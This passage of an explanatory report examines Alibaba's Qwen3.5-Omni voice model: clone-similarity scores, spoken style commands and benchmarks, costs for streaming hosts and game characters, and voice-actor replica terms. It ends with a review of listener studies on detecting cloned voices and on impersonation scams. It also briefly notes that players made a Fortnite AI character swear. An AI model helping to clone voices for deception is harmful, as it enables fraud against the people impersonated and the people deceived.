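To interpret a score of 0.79, readers need to compare it with the scores of real recordings. The score is not a percentage, so it doesn't mean that the clone has 79% of the original voice or would fool 79% of listeners.

In MiniMax's test, two real recordings of the same person had an average similarity of 0.750 in Chinese and 0.730 in English. Plus's average of 0.785 is higher than both, although it comes from different speakers and sentences. The Qwen team didn't report the similarity of real recordings for the languages in its own tests, so the two can't be compared directly.

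A cloned voice can resemble a recording of a person more closely than a second recording of that person does. People sound different when they are tired, have a cold or use another microphone, and the verification model detects some of these differences. The clone imitates one recording, including the speaker's mood and perhaps the sound of the microphone, and the test compares it with that same recording. The score therefore measures likeness to the sample, whereas someone who knows the speaker compares the clone with years of hearing them talk.

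Listeners also notice things that the similarity score measures poorly. A verification model is trained to recognise a person whatever they say, which may lead it to ignore pauses, emphasis and emotion. A friend may recognise someone mainly by their laugh or the way they begin a story. In MiniMax's experiment, listeners found the version with the higher similarity score less natural.

A average score can be high even when some sentences are poor. If 90 sentences score 0.82 and ten score 0.52, the average is still 0.79. Someone in a long conversation would hear the poor sentences, and a single one might reveal that the voice is cloned. The published tests score sentences separately, so they don't show whether the voice stays the same throughout a live conversation, which can last two hours.

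On the other hand, a listener may be easier to convince than a close comparison suggests. A customer who has never heard the original speaker has nothing to compare the clone with, and a poor telephone line would hide small flaws. Listening experiments would be needed to find out whether people can tell that a voice is cloned, and the *Qwen3.5-Omni Technical Report* doesn't include any for its cloned voices.

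No outside group appears to have published a test of how closely Qwen3.5-Omni's clones match the original speakers. Wang and colleagues compared Confucius4-TTS with Alibaba's CosyVoice and Qwen3-TTS models, which anyone can download, but not with Qwen3.5-Omni.

Repeating the Qwen team's test would be cheap, because the 20 languages need 40 voices, well within the free allowance. It would be harder to control the wording, because customers can't send text directly to the Talker. The researchers would have to ask the model to read each sentence aloud, and the Thinker might change a word or add a remark. The live service returns a transcript with each answer, so they could check whether a wrong word came from the Thinker or from the voice.

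## Changing volume, speed and emotion by spoken command

A user can say "speak faster" and should hear the next answer at a quicker pace. Saying it while the model is talking interrupts the model, so the change comes with a new response rather than mid-sentence.

Alibaba Cloud's sample settings for a live session have no field for speed or volume. Qwen's *Stream TTS in real time*, which covers the company's separate text-to-speech service, lists speech rate, pitch and volume as adjustable settings, alongside instructions in ordinary language. A numeric setting lets the developer choose how much faster the voice should be, while a spoken request leaves that to the model.

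### Commands, unasked changes and preset voices

The voice can also change without a command, because the Talker adapts its tone to the conversation and developers can choose among voices:

| | Who decides | What changes | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spoken command | The user, during the conversation | Volume, speed or emotion | "Speak louder" |
| Unasked adaptation | The model | Loudness, rhythm and emotion | A gentler voice after bad news |
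| Preset voice | The developer, in the session settings | The apparent speaker | A voice named "Cherry" |

At launch, Alibaba offered 55 preset voices, 47 of them multilingual and eight for Chinese dialects. The preset determines who seems to be speaking, and a command changes how that speaker talks. With a command like "Sound like an old man", however, the user is asking for a different speaker while the preset stays the same.

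Spoken commands are harder to test when the Talker also adapts its voice without being asked. If someone says "speak cheerfully" in a cheerful voice, the Talker may answer cheerfully only because it matched the user's tone. A fair test therefore needs commands spoken in a neutral voice.

### How a command reaches the Talker

The Thinker interprets the request but outputs only text. If a user says "speak faster, and what's the capital of Peru?", the text is "Lima" at any speed, so the Talker needs some other signal to speak faster.

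The *Qwen3.5-Omni Technical Report* describes two possible routes. The first is the conversation itself. The Talker receives encoded representations of what the user said, including the request. If the Thinker begins its answer with "Sure, I'll speak faster", the Talker also gets the request as plain text.

The other route is the voice description in the Talker's system prompt, where "fast and fairly loud" would be a more direct instruction. But the prompt comes before the conversation, so the service would have to rewrite it after every spoken request. The Qwen team doesn't mention rewriting and calls the control "end-to-end", which suggests the Talker usually takes the request from the conversation.

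### Training the Talker

The Talker also has to learn what "faster" should do to its voice. The Qwen team trained it in four stages:

1. **General training.** The Talker's first tasks included "instruction-following speech generation", in which the model has to produce speech that fits an instruction.
2. **Long-context training.** The team continued on the better recordings and extended the length of input that the Talker can handle. It also used Qwen3-Omni-Captioner, a model that describes sound in words, to reduce errors that the Talker had learned from noisy data.
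3. **Preference training.** People judged pairs of outputs, and the team trained the Talker to favour the ones they preferred.
4. **Speaker fine-tuning.** A short final round taught the Talker the voices of particular speakers. The team says it also made the speech more expressive and easier to control.

The third stage uses direct preference optimisation (DPO). Tian, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Interactive TTS*, applied a version of DPO to another Alibaba speech model and wrote out the formula. In simplified notation, the loss for each pair of recordings is:

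loss = −log σ( β [ log( *p*(*w*) / *p*₀(*w*) ) − log( *p*(*l*) / *p*₀(*l*) ) ] )

Here *w* is the preferred recording and *l* is the rejected one. The model in training assigns a recording the probability *p*, and a frozen copy made before this stage assigns it *p*₀. The constant β sets the strength of the effect, and σ converts any number into a value between 0 and 1. Training reduces the loss by increasing the ratio *p*/*p*₀ for *w* relative to the same ratio for *l*.

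How this stage affects spoken commands depends on what the judges were asked, which the Qwen team doesn't report. It would help if they chose the recording that followed an instruction better. If they chose the more natural one, it could weaken the response to strong commands, because shouting and very fast speech often sound less natural.

The team also used rule-based rewards with GSPO, a method that generates several attempts at a task and makes the higher-scoring ones more likely. A rule could easily check speaking rate, but the team hasn't listed its rules.

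The final stage probably produced the preset voices. A customer's cloned voice doesn't go through it, so commands may work better with a preset.

### Measuring whether the voice obeyed

Software can measure speaking speed by counting words or syllables per minute. It can measure volume as root mean square (RMS) energy, the square root of the average of the squared values in the sound wave.

Both measurements need a baseline, so Lin, Chiang and Lee (2025), in *Style Amnesia*, had each model read the text of its answer again at a normal pace and volume, then checked whether the original answer was faster or louder. Timing the whole answer would be misleading, because a model can finish sooner by using fewer words, as Gemini Live did when told to speak fast. Any difference in the right direction counted as a success, so a model that ignored the command would still pass about half the time.

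Zhao, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *StyleBench*, also measured how much the voice changed. If *S*₁ is the speed or volume of one answer and *S*₂ that of the next, then:

change = |*S*₂ − *S*₁| / *S*₁ × 100%

After the first command, Qwen2.5-Omni changed its volume as requested in only 46% of cases, by an average of 7.5%. That is about 0.6 decibels in RMS energy, which most listeners would hardly notice.

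Emotion is harder to measure. Zhao and colleagues found that an emotion classifier's confidence scores quickly approached the maximum, so the scores couldn't show whether a voice had become happier from one turn to the next. They used human listeners instead. Lin and colleagues used a classifier, but its agreement with people was only moderate. Its Cohen's kappa was 0.48, compared with 0.81 for their accent classifier, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement.

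The words can also influence the judgement, since "What wonderful news!" seems happy even in a flat voice. In one test, Tian and colleagues used neutral sentences for half of the 6,300 samples, so that most of the emotion had to come from the voice.

The *Qwen3.5-Omni Technical Report* gives no score for obeying commands about volume, speed or emotion. The closest result is Plus's 99.8 on the oral conversation part of URO-Bench, which includes tasks called GenStyle. But the team used text answers for this test too, so the score doesn't measure whether the voice changed.

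### Results on VStyle

The best public evidence comes from a test that Zhan, Han and colleagues (2025) introduced in *VStyle*. It has 1,523 spoken prompts in English and Chinese, divided into four categories:

- **Acoustic attributes:** direct requests about speed, volume, pitch, emotion, age or gender.
- **Natural-language instructions:** freer descriptions of a style, including changes within one answer.
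- **Role-play:** speaking as a character or in a particular scene.
- **Empathy:** responding to an emotional user who asks the model to talk as a friend but doesn't mention a style.

The test therefore covers both commands and unasked adaptation. Only the empathy prompts use a deliberately emotional voice.

Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro scores each answer from 1 to 5. An answer with the wrong content gets 1, however good the voice is. The right content in the wrong style gets 2, a partly correct style gets 3, and a fully correct style gets 4 or 5, depending on how natural it sounds. Zhan and colleagues found that these scores correlated with the average ratings of five people at 0.77 in English and 0.73 in Chinese, about as high as the correlation between individual raters.

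Tian and colleagues, who work at Alibaba, ran the test on Qwen3.5-Omni-Plus and nine other conversational voice models. These are six of the ten:

| System | Speed | Volume | Emotion | Empathy | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-Audio-3.0-Realtime (Alibaba) | 4.08 | 3.92 | 3.85 | 3.11 | 3.64 |
| GPT-4o Audio (OpenAI) | 3.45 | 4.05 | 3.62 | 3.68 | 3.53 |
| Doubao (ByteDance) | 3.75 | 3.95 | 3.87 | 3.47 | 3.46 |
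| Qwen3.5-Omni-Plus | 2.88 | 2.95 | 3.48 | 3.36 | 2.85 |
| Qwen2.5-Omni | 2.33 | 2.25 | 3.00 | 3.02 | 2.48 |
| Qwen3-Omni | 2.31 | 2.02 | 2.92 | 3.00 | 2.42 |

Qwen3.5-Omni follows these commands better than Qwen3-Omni, especially for volume, which supports Alibaba's description of voice control as a new capability. But it is well behind the leading systems, including the older GPT-4o Audio. Its average score of 2.88 for speed could reflect either of two very different experiences for a user. Most answers may have been partly right, or the model may have fully obeyed in 44% of cases (scoring 4) and ignored the command in the rest (scoring 2).

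Small differences in the table may be due to chance. All of Zhan and colleagues' scores for speed and volume are multiples of 0.05, which suggests 20 prompts per language for each attribute, or 40 in total.

The scores also combine mistakes in the words with mistakes in the voice. When Tian and colleagues gave Qwen3-Omni's Talker answers written by Qwen-Audio-3.0-Realtime, its overall score rose from 2.42 to 3.22 and its volume score from 2.02 to 3.00. Much of Qwen3-Omni's problem was therefore in the text it produced, and the same may be true of Qwen3.5-Omni. One likely cause is combining requests for a sentence and a style in one prompt. For a similar test in *Audio-Aware Large Language Models as Judges for Speaking Styles*, Chiang, Wang and colleagues (2025) had to split such requests into two turns because models had trouble interpreting them.

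Qwen3.5-Omni does relatively well at empathy, coming third of the ten and beating Alibaba's newer audio model. Supportive words also count towards this score, so it doesn't measure tone alone.

A second test in *Interactive TTS*, SpeechParaling-Bench, shows a similar pattern. An AI judge compared each answer with one from Gemini in English or Doubao in Chinese. When it had to adapt to a situation, Qwen3.5-Omni-Plus won 39.2% of comparisons, down from 47.4% for the older Qwen3-Omni. When it had to control a particular feature of the voice, it won only 7.2%, up from 1.3%.

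### When the right response is unclear

**Conflicts with the developer.** A hotel's developer might tell the model to sound calm and professional, while a guest asks it to talk like an excited football commentator. The *Qwen3.5-Omni Technical Report* describes no rule for choosing between them. Lin and colleagues found that most of the models they tested followed style instructions less well when they came from the developer's system message than from the user. For "speak sadly", the success rate fell by about 30 percentage points in GPT-4o and 50 in GPT-4o mini. If Qwen3.5-Omni behaves the same way, it will often follow the guest's request over the developer's. That is useful when a guest with poor hearing asks for slower, louder speech, but the hotel may not want its assistant to sound like a football commentator.

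"Calmer" could mean slower, quieter or lower in pitch, and the user doesn't specify by how much. The user may not hear a first change that is too small, while one that is too large leaves little room for a second request. When Zhao and colleagues tested the model Kimi-Audio, it became angrier as requested in 69% of cases the first time but only 16% the second, partly because its first change was already so strong.

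The size of each step also varies between models. At their average rates of change, two successful requests to speak faster would take Kimi-Audio from 240 syllables per minute to about 380, and Qwen2.5-Omni from 240 to only about 280.

**How long a change should last.** "Say that again, slowly" applies to one sentence, while "speak slowly, I'm learning English" should apply to the whole session. VStyle scores single answers, so it can't test whether a model makes this distinction. Lin and colleagues asked five models to keep a style throughout a conversation, and none kept it consistently over four answers. GPT-4o mini's success rate for sadness was on average 65 points lower in the later answers than in the first, although the model could still state the instruction correctly every time. When they made it repeat the instruction before each answer, the drop was 30 points.

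A chain of separate models did better with emotions, losing at most 3 points, because its speech synthesiser received the style instruction again at every turn. Alibaba's software could do the same for Qwen3.5-Omni by adding lasting requests to its Talker prompt. The original request can also drop out of the model's memory during a long session. According to Alibaba Cloud's *Qwen-Audio real-time voice model*, the Plus version of Qwen-Audio-3.0-Realtime discards older history after 50 audio turns or 300 seconds of audio.

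If a customer clones a voice from a neutral recording and a user then asks for cheerful speech, the Talker has no example of that person sounding cheerful, so it has to apply what it learned from other speakers. The result may be too neutral, or cheerful but less like the original person.

Tian and colleagues reduced this conflict in Alibaba's Qwen3-TTS. They had the model generate several versions of each sentence, used Gemini to pick the one that best combined the requested style with the original voice, and trained the model on the selected versions. After five rounds of this and a stage of preference training, the share of samples with the requested style rose from 79.5% to 89.6%, and listeners' ratings of how well the voice stayed the same rose from 4.12 to 4.51.

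Developers can't retrain Qwen3.5-Omni's Talker, but they could clone the same person's voice twice, once from a neutral recording and once from a cheerful one. Their own software would then have to recognise the user's request and switch voices.

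## Use in live streaming and games

Neither Qwen's product page for the live version of Flash nor Alibaba Cloud's developer guide lists live streaming or games as a use for Qwen3.5-Omni. The product page lists text creation, voice assistants and multimedia analysis, and the guide suggests voice chat and customer service. The model's three voice features still seem to suit shopping streams and video games. For example, a sales host could speak in a well-known presenter's voice, and a game character could stop talking when the player cuts in.

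The uses reported for Alibaba's later models are a little closer to live streaming and games. DoNews' *阿里发布Qwen-Audio-3.0-Realtime语音模型* (2026), a notice labelled as machine-generated, lists entertainment and emotional companionship as uses for Qwen-Audio-3.0-Realtime. 凤凰网科技's *阿里发布Qwen3.8-Omni-Flash* (2026) reports uses for Qwen3.8-Omni-Flash that include translating short dramas and narrating films, which is editing work, not live conversation. 凤凰网科技's *阿里Qwen-Audio-3.0语音模型上线* (2026) names three products that already use the Qwen-Audio-3.0 models, all Alibaba's own: the Qwen app, an office product and the coding tool Qoder.

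The worked examples below show what a shop or studio could build with Qwen3.5-Omni. The real broadcast and game described alongside them used other companies' models.

### An AI host answering viewers

Qwen3.5-Omni's live interface is awkward for AI hosts on shopping streams, where most viewers type their questions as comments. At launch, Alibaba Cloud required audio with every input and made images optional. A shop using the model as a host would therefore need a second program to read each comment aloud to it.

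The interface for uploaded files fits better. According to Alibaba Cloud's *Qwen-Omni*, the guide to that interface, it accepts typed text, answers in speech, supports cloned voices and follows instructions about volume, speed and emotion. One answer could work like this:

1. The shop's software collects the comments and picks one, such as "Does it work on 110 volts?"
2. It looks up the product's details, price and stock, and sends them to the model with the question.
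3. The model generates the answer in the presenter's cloned voice.
4. The software checks the text and plays the sound.
5. A separate program animates the presenter's face, because Qwen3.5-Omni produces only text and speech.

Semantic interruption plays no part here because viewers type their comments instead of speaking. The live version's fast response also matters little, since viewers can wait five seconds for an answer. That wait gives the software time to catch a wrong price before anyone hears it, whereas in a live conversation the spoken reply would already have started.

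Choosing which comments to answer may be the hardest step. If 300 arrive in a minute and each answer takes 15 seconds, the host can answer only four of them in that minute. The shop has to decide whether to favour common questions, likely buyers or complaints, and none of the voice features helps with that.

The host's tone also needs to change, for example from a calm explanation to an excited countdown. The audience would hear a producer call out "speak faster" during the broadcast, so the instruction has to go into the request for that answer. Since the model is weak at following speed commands, it is safer for a shop to generate the countdown in advance and listen to it before it airs.

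### When viewers speak to the host

A shop that lets viewers join its stream by voice would need the live interface. With one caller at a time, all three features are useful. The AI host can speak in a cloned voice, keep talking through an "uh-huh", stop for "no, I meant the smaller one" and slow down on request.

If the shop mixes several callers' voices into one channel, the model receives a single stream of overlapping speech. The server ends a turn only after a silence, which may not come in a lively group, so the host would not reply. The shop could open a separate connection for each caller, and Alibaba Cloud sets no separate limit on simultaneous connections. But the audience can follow only one answer at a time, so the shop still needs a queue and a way to mute waiting callers.

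Sessions are limited to 120 minutes, so a six-hour broadcast needs at least three connections. The server closes each one when time runs out, even mid-sentence. The shop's software could hide the change by opening the next connection a few minutes early and switching between answers. The new session starts without the old conversation, so the software also has to pass on a written summary that includes details such as which discounts the host has promised.

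The Flash version of Qwen3.5-Omni keeps at most 80 turns or 480 seconds of audio, whichever limit it reaches first, and the Plus version keeps 100 turns or 600 seconds. If only the callers' speech counts toward the limit and each question lasts ten seconds, Flash starts to drop the earliest questions after 48.

The live service can't use web search and developer-supplied tools in the same session, so the shop also has to choose between them. A sales host needs the tools to check stock and prices in the shop's own database.

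### What an AI host has sold

The best-known Chinese example is a 15 June 2025 broadcast on Youxuan, the shopping platform of the internet company Baidu. Digital copies of the entrepreneur and celebrity live-stream seller Luo Yonghao and his co-host sold goods for more than six hours, using words generated by Baidu's own AI model. Baidu reported over 13 million viewers and sales of 55 million yuan.

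These are the platform's own figures for an event it had promoted. Live-stream sales totals in China are also usually gross merchandise value, which counts orders before cancellations and returns. Luo already had a large following, and many viewers must have come out of curiosity about the copies. The result shows that people will buy from an AI host, but it can't show how much the AI contributed to sales. To measure that, a shop could alternate between a human and an AI host on comparable days, with the same products and discounts, and count the orders that customers kept.

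Luo's sales came to roughly 9 million yuan an hour, so a few yuan's difference in the price of speech would not matter. The price matters more to a small shop that wants a host overnight, when an hour might bring in a few hundred yuan.

### The price of an hour of conversation

For billing, each second of the user's speech counts as 7 tokens and each second of the model's speech as 12.5. Alibaba Cloud's *Model inference pricing* lists the Beijing prices per million audio tokens as 27 yuan for input and 107 yuan for output with Flash, and 80 yuan for input and 300 yuan for output with Plus. The text that accompanies the speech is free with both models.

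If a user and Flash each talk for half of an hour, the new speech costs:

- **User:** 1,800 seconds × 7 = 12,600 tokens, or 0.34 yuan
- **Model:** 1,800 seconds × 12.5 = 22,500 tokens, or 2.41 yuan

The total is about 2.7 yuan, but the real bill would be several times higher, because with every answer Alibaba charges again for all the earlier conversation still in the model's context. If every question lasts ten seconds, or 70 tokens, Alibaba bills 70 tokens of the user's audio for the first answer, 140 for the second and 210 for the third. After 48 questions, Flash reaches its limit of 480 seconds, and each answer from then on is billed for 3,360 tokens.

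If questions and answers each last ten seconds, an hour holds 180 exchanges. The input audio then totals about 526,000 tokens instead of 12,600 and costs 14.2 yuan. The model's earlier answers also count as input. If Alibaba counts them as text, at about 200 tokens per minute of speech, they add another 0.8 yuan.

| Model | New speech only, Beijing | With remembered conversation, Beijing | With remembered conversation, Singapore |
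|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-Omni Flash | 2.7 yuan | 17.4 yuan | 21.7 yuan |
| Qwen3.5-Omni Plus | 7.8 yuan | 60.3 yuan | 93.3 yuan |
| Qwen3.8-Omni-Flash | 0.4 yuan | 4.5 yuan | 5.1 yuan |

These estimates leave out the developer's written instructions, tools and images. The row for Qwen3.8 is based on a line in the price list that has no model name. That line lists separate charges for spoken output and its text, which is how Alibaba bills this model.

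By this estimate, moving from Plus to the newer model, Qwen3.8-Omni-Flash, cuts the price of a live conversation by about 92%, and moving from Flash cuts it by 74%. Alibaba advertised a cut of more than 98% for audio input when it released the new model. That matches the drop from 53 yuan per million tokens for Plus to 0.8 yuan for the new model on the interface for uploaded files. The new model answers only in text there, so a shop that wants a talking host wouldn't get the full reduction.

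Because remembered speech makes up most of the bill, developers can save money by ending the session when one caller leaves and starting a new one for the next. An open connection costs nothing by itself. With automatic detection, Alibaba doesn't charge for silence that the server filters out, but in manual mode it charges for any silence the device submits. If a cough sets off an unwanted answer, that answer costs more late in a session. When Flash's memory is full, the input audio for the answer alone costs 0.09 yuan.

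The host that answers typed comments is cheaper to run, because the shop decides how much earlier conversation to send. If the host talks nonstop for an hour, giving 240 answers of 15 seconds each, and each request includes 2,000 tokens of product information, the hour costs about 4.3 yuan with Flash and 13 yuan with Plus on the interface for uploaded files.

### A game character that talks with the player

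An innkeeper in a role-playing game might be able to talk about anything in the village. A player could ask about a missing merchant, interrupt with another question and come back later to ask more.

The studio can cover Flash's default delay of just over a second with an animation, such as the innkeeper putting down a glass. That wouldn't work for a teammate in a shooting game, where a warning a second late may be useless. Lowering the silence setting to 500 ms, the low end of what Alibaba Cloud suggests for exchanges with short answers, cuts the delay to about 0.74 seconds. The innkeeper would then interrupt more often when the player pauses to think.

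According to Alibaba Cloud's guide, the semantic mode may fail to respond to valid short answers. For example, it might miss a player's "yes" when the innkeeper asks, "Will you look for him?" The guide recommends another mode, but Qwen3.5-Omni doesn't have it. A studio could add a button for important choices.

If a player uses loudspeakers, the microphone can pick up the game's own sound. The semantic mode should ignore effects such as swords and thunder, but an innkeeper voiced by the model might stop to answer another character's dialogue or a song with lyrics. Headphones or a push-to-talk button would prevent most of this. However, WebRTC connections don't support Alibaba's manual mode, so a studio that relies on WebRTC's echo cancellation can't use that mode for push-to-talk.

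A player may spend 40 hours in a game, far longer than the model's memory covers. If the player promises an innkeeper to find a merchant and returns the next evening, the innkeeper will know about the promise only if the game has saved it as text and included it in the new session's instructions. The game should also keep its own record of facts, such as which characters are dead, because a language model can generate answers that contradict them.

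A game character can keep one preset or cloned voice throughout the game, but it could sound different if Alibaba updates the underlying model. Developers usually guard against this by choosing a snapshot, a dated version of the model that doesn't change. However, Alibaba Cloud's guide to the interface for uploaded files says that snapshots don't yet support cloned voices. If the live service has the same restriction, studios can't use a snapshot for characters with cloned voices.

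### Running the character for many players

Players usually talk to game characters in short, occasional exchanges, unlike the steadier conversation of a phone call. If a player speaks to an innkeeper character for five seconds once a minute and the innkeeper answers for ten seconds, an hour of play costs about 2.7 yuan with Qwen3.5-Omni-Flash and about 0.6 yuan with Qwen3.8-Omni-Flash, including the cost of remembering earlier conversation.

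A player who pays 200 yuan for the game would use up the whole price in about 73 hours with Flash, leaving nothing for the studio's other costs. The studio could cover this running cost more easily with a subscription than with a single purchase, or it could limit open conversation to a few characters.

Sending the model images of the game would more than double the cost. By Alibaba Cloud's sample formula, the two minutes of images that Flash can retain come to 18,000 tokens at 640 × 480 pixels. These tokens are charged again with each answer, so 60 answers an hour would add about 3.6 yuan. A studio could avoid this cost by describing the scene in text, since the game already tracks where everything is.

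The limits on each customer's account are a bigger obstacle at launch. Qwen lists 60 requests and 100,000 tokens per minute for the live version of Flash. Opening a connection counts as a request, so 10,000 players would need nearly three hours to connect. If the token limit counts both input and output, it would support only about 45 players talking at the rate above. A studio would have to get much higher limits from Alibaba before releasing such a game.

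### Darth Vader in Fortnite

In May 2025, Epic Games made a talking AI character available on a large scale by adding Darth Vader to Fortnite. Google's Gemini generated the character's lines, and ElevenLabs supplied a copy of James Earl Jones's voice. Jones had died the year before, and his family had agreed to the use of his voice. Players soon got the character to swear, and Epic quickly released a fix.

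The family consented to the use of the voice, but nobody could approve each sentence in advance. The same would be true if a studio cloned an actor's voice for Qwen3.5-Omni.

SAG-AFTRA, the American union for screen and voice performers, filed a charge with the US labour board within days. It acknowledged that performers and their families can license a voice, but objected that an Epic subsidiary had replaced work done by union members without first bargaining over the change. Consent from a voice's owner therefore doesn't settle the dispute with the actors who might otherwise have had the job.

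### Voice actors' terms for replicas

Game performers were on strike at the time, and AI was one of the main issues. In an earlier notice to members about a separate deal with the voice company Replica Studios, SAG-AFTRA had stressed that it was still negotiating protections with the major game companies. The strike lasted nearly a year. Members approved a new Interactive Media Agreement with 95% of the vote (Frankfurt Kurnit, *New SAG-AFTRA 2025 Interactive Media Agreement Approved by Members*), and the union announced the result on 9 July 2025.

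SAG-AFTRA's video game agreement requires companies, with limited exceptions, to get separate written consent before they create or use a performer's digital replica. The consent must be clearly presented and reasonably specific, according to the legal summary in Mondaq's *SAG-AFTRA's New Video Game Agreement*. The agreement also covers replicas that a company makes without a recording session under the contract, from existing material or by giving an AI tool the performer's name. The performer and the company freely negotiate the pay for these replicas. A voice cloned from 15 seconds of an old interview would probably belong in this group.

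Slator's *Voice Actors to Vote on New Video Game Agreement Regarding AI Speech Technology* describes the agreement's exemption for ordinary sound editing, such as changing the speed, pitch or tone of existing material. A vocal replica, by contrast, can generate new material by algorithm. Speeding up an actor's recorded line is therefore editing, but having a cloned voice say a new line faster is using a replica, even though the player may hear little difference.

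Performers can also suspend their consent to the use of their replicas during a strike, according to GamesBeat's *SAG-AFTRA board approves agreement with game companies on AI and new contract*. For recorded dialogue, this would mainly affect future work. But a character that generates its lines live uses the replica whenever it speaks. If the suspension reaches games already on sale, the innkeeper would need a substitute voice or have to stop talking. A studio could prepare by keeping a preset voice ready.

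Performers' pay rose by 15.17% when the agreement was approved, with further rises of 3% each November from 2025 to 2027, or about 26% in total. The agreement runs until October 2028. A separate SAG-AFTRA contract for games with budgets between $250,000 and $30 million also requires informed consent and payment for replicas.

These terms bind companies that have signed with the union, including Activision, Electronic Arts and Disney. A studio that hasn't signed can use Qwen3.5-Omni without following them, although national laws on consent and labelling may still apply.

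## Does the model make impersonation easier?

Qwen3.5-Omni can copy a voice from a short sample and hold a conversation in it. Critics of such models could argue as follows:

1. A usable clone needs only seconds of audio.
2. Listeners often can't tell a clone from the original.
3. A clone that converses, copes with interruptions and varies its emotion deceives people better than a recording does.
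4. A widely sold service puts such a clone within more people's reach.
5. Impersonation therefore becomes easier.

There is good evidence that a short sample is enough to clone a voice and that listeners make mistakes when telling cloned voices from real ones. There is little evidence about impersonation in live conversation. How much selling the service makes impersonation easier depends on what people could already buy or download in March 2026.

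### How little audio a clone needs

Some systems can clone a voice from less than the 10 to 20 seconds of speech Alibaba recommends for Qwen3.5-Omni. The Qwen Team's *Qwen3-TTS Technical Report* (2026) advertises cloning from three seconds, and most people who have posted a video of themselves talking have published that much.

Poor recordings used to hinder voice cloning more than short ones did, but newer models handle them better. *Qwen-Audio-3.0-TTS* (2026), a July report on another Alibaba speech model, describes cloning voices from noisy and echoing real-world recordings. Speaker similarity was 0.76 for the noisy samples and 0.74 for the echoing ones, compared with 0.66 and 0.63 for Qwen3-TTS.

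Whether a cloned voice is usable also depends on the kind of speech it has to produce. *Beyond the Benchmark* (Baroudi, Labrak and colleagues, 2026) compared Qwen3-TTS with three other cloning systems on read speech, meetings, emotional speech and air traffic control. Qwen3-TTS produced the clearest speech but had weaker rhythm and intonation than the other systems. The kind of speech explained four times as much of the variation in results as the choice of system.

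### Who is speaking, and is the voice real?

Someone who uses a cloned voice to pose as a listener's relative needs the listener to mistake it for the relative's voice, but someone posing as an unknown bank clerk only needs the listener to believe the voice is human.

Barrington, Cooper and Farid (2024), in *People are poorly equipped to detect AI-powered voice clones*, tested voice clones on 604 listeners. They used ElevenLabs to clone the voices of 220 Americans from two responses each. A group of 304 listeners, who did not know that some voices were artificial, heard pairs of clips and said whether the same person was speaking in both.

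In *VIPBench*, Tang and Groh (2026) asked 1,290 listeners the same question about 100 American public figures, whose voices they cloned with a commercial system from Cartesia. The table shows how often listeners answered "same person". Barrington and colleagues' figures are for the median listener, and Tang and Groh's are averages.

| Pair of clips | Barrington and colleagues | Tang and Groh |
|---|---|---|
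| Two real recordings of one person | 100% | 69% |
| A real recording and a clone of that person | 83% | 59% |
| Real recordings of two people | 11% | 26% |

The lower rate for clones in *VIPBench* may reflect the choice of recordings rather than the quality of Cartesia's clones. Tang and Groh paired real recordings from different interviews, and people often mistake two recordings of one unfamiliar speaker for two different people. When both clips came from the same recording, listeners answered "same" 91% of the time. The speakers in the earlier study recorded all their responses through one web application, so their microphone and room probably changed less.

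Clones also varied in quality. In 26% of the 400 pairs of a person's real voice and its clone, most of Tang and Groh's listeners heard two different people. Listeners were also less likely to accept a clone as the same person than a real recording to which speaker-recognition software gave the same high similarity score.

Barrington and colleagues played single clips to another 300 listeners to find out whether people can tell that a voice is artificial. Lavan, Irvine and colleagues (2025) did the same with 40 human voices and ElevenLabs clones of them in *Voice clones sound realistic but not (yet) hyperrealistic*. Their second test below also included 40 generic AI voices, which don't imitate a specific person.

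| Test | Listeners | Clones judged human | Real voices judged human |
|---|---|---|---|
| Barrington and colleagues | 300 | 39% | 67% |
| Lavan and colleagues, clones and real voices | 50 | 58% | 62% |
| Lavan and colleagues, generic AI voices added | 50 | 70% | 72% |

Listeners in Lavan and colleagues' study could barely tell cloned voices from real ones, while those in Barrington and colleagues' study did somewhat better. Differences in how the clips were made probably explain much of the gap. Lavan and colleagues made each clone from about four minutes of speech, used only short sentences read aloud, and removed breaths and background noise from all the clips. Barrington and colleagues kept those sounds and included unscripted answers, which listeners judged more accurately. Every listener correctly identified six of the clips in that study, all of them real recordings with mouth clicks,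 background noise and several "ums".

In Lavan and colleagues' work, listeners also doubted real voices more when the other voices were clones. They judged the same human recordings to be human 81% of the time among generic AI voices, but only 62% of the time among clones. Generic voices were easier to detect than clones, and listeners took them for human in about 40% of cases.

A little practice doesn't seem to help people much in telling cloned voices from real ones. In *Short-Term Perceptual Training Modulates Neural Responses to Deepfake Speech*, Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) tested 30 Mandarin speakers on clones of three people's voices, made with a free, open-source tool. The listeners did poorly and hardly improved after 12 minutes of clips labelled "human" or "AI", although their brain responses to the two kinds of speech began to differ.

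*Can You Tell It's AI?* (Bhatti, Ahtisham and colleagues, 2026) tested 22 listeners on 16 clips of the opening lines of scam calls. They correctly identified the voices as AI or human only 37.5% of the time, which is worse than guessing. But the clips came from two generic AI voices and two people reading a script, so the result may reflect those four voices more than listeners' general ability.

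None of these experiments included Qwen3.5-Omni, so they suggest only by analogy with similar systems that listeners would often fail to notice a good clone made with it. The listeners were concentrating on the voices, and Barrington and colleagues point out that people in everyday situations may be less attentive and easier to fool.

### Voices that the listener knows

Most of this evidence comes from people listening to strangers' voices. *VIPBench* used public figures, but listeners still failed to pick the speaker's name from a short list in 78% of trials. These results may not apply to a parent who gets a call from someone impersonating their daughter, because the parent has known the real voice for years.

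Familiarity with a voice may make a clone of it less convincing. In *Perception and Social Evaluation of Cloned and Recorded Voices*, 47 people rated recordings and clones of their own voice and a friend's, and 47 strangers rated the same voices. The strangers tended to find the clones more trustworthy, attractive and competent than the recordings. People who knew the voices rated the clones lower than the recordings or about the same.

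But people can recognise a friend's voice in an imperfect clone. In *Known-Voice Cloning and the Limits of Personality Transfer for Character Design* (2026), participants often recognised a familiar person in a cloned voice, even though the voice didn't evoke their broader impression of that person.

The experiment closest to a family emergency scam is *You Creep! It Really Worked!* (2025), in which seven pairs of relatives or friends acted out the scam. The person answering heard the other's cloned voice, calling from a number they trusted, and found the call highly persuasive. Fourteen participants are too few for a reliable success rate, and the trusted number may have mattered as much as the voice.

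Voice cloning should help an impersonator most when the victim knows the voice. If the victim has never heard a particular police officer speak, any confident stranger can claim to be that officer without cloning the voice. However, the experiments with familiar voices are the smallest.

### Does a clone that talks back deceive better?

A voice clone that can converse should be able to keep up a deception for longer than a recording, which can't answer questions such as "Which hospital are you in?" But each answer gives the listener more speech to judge. Barrington and colleagues found that people identified longer clips and unscripted speech more accurately, and suggest that listeners could expose a clone by asking open-ended questions.

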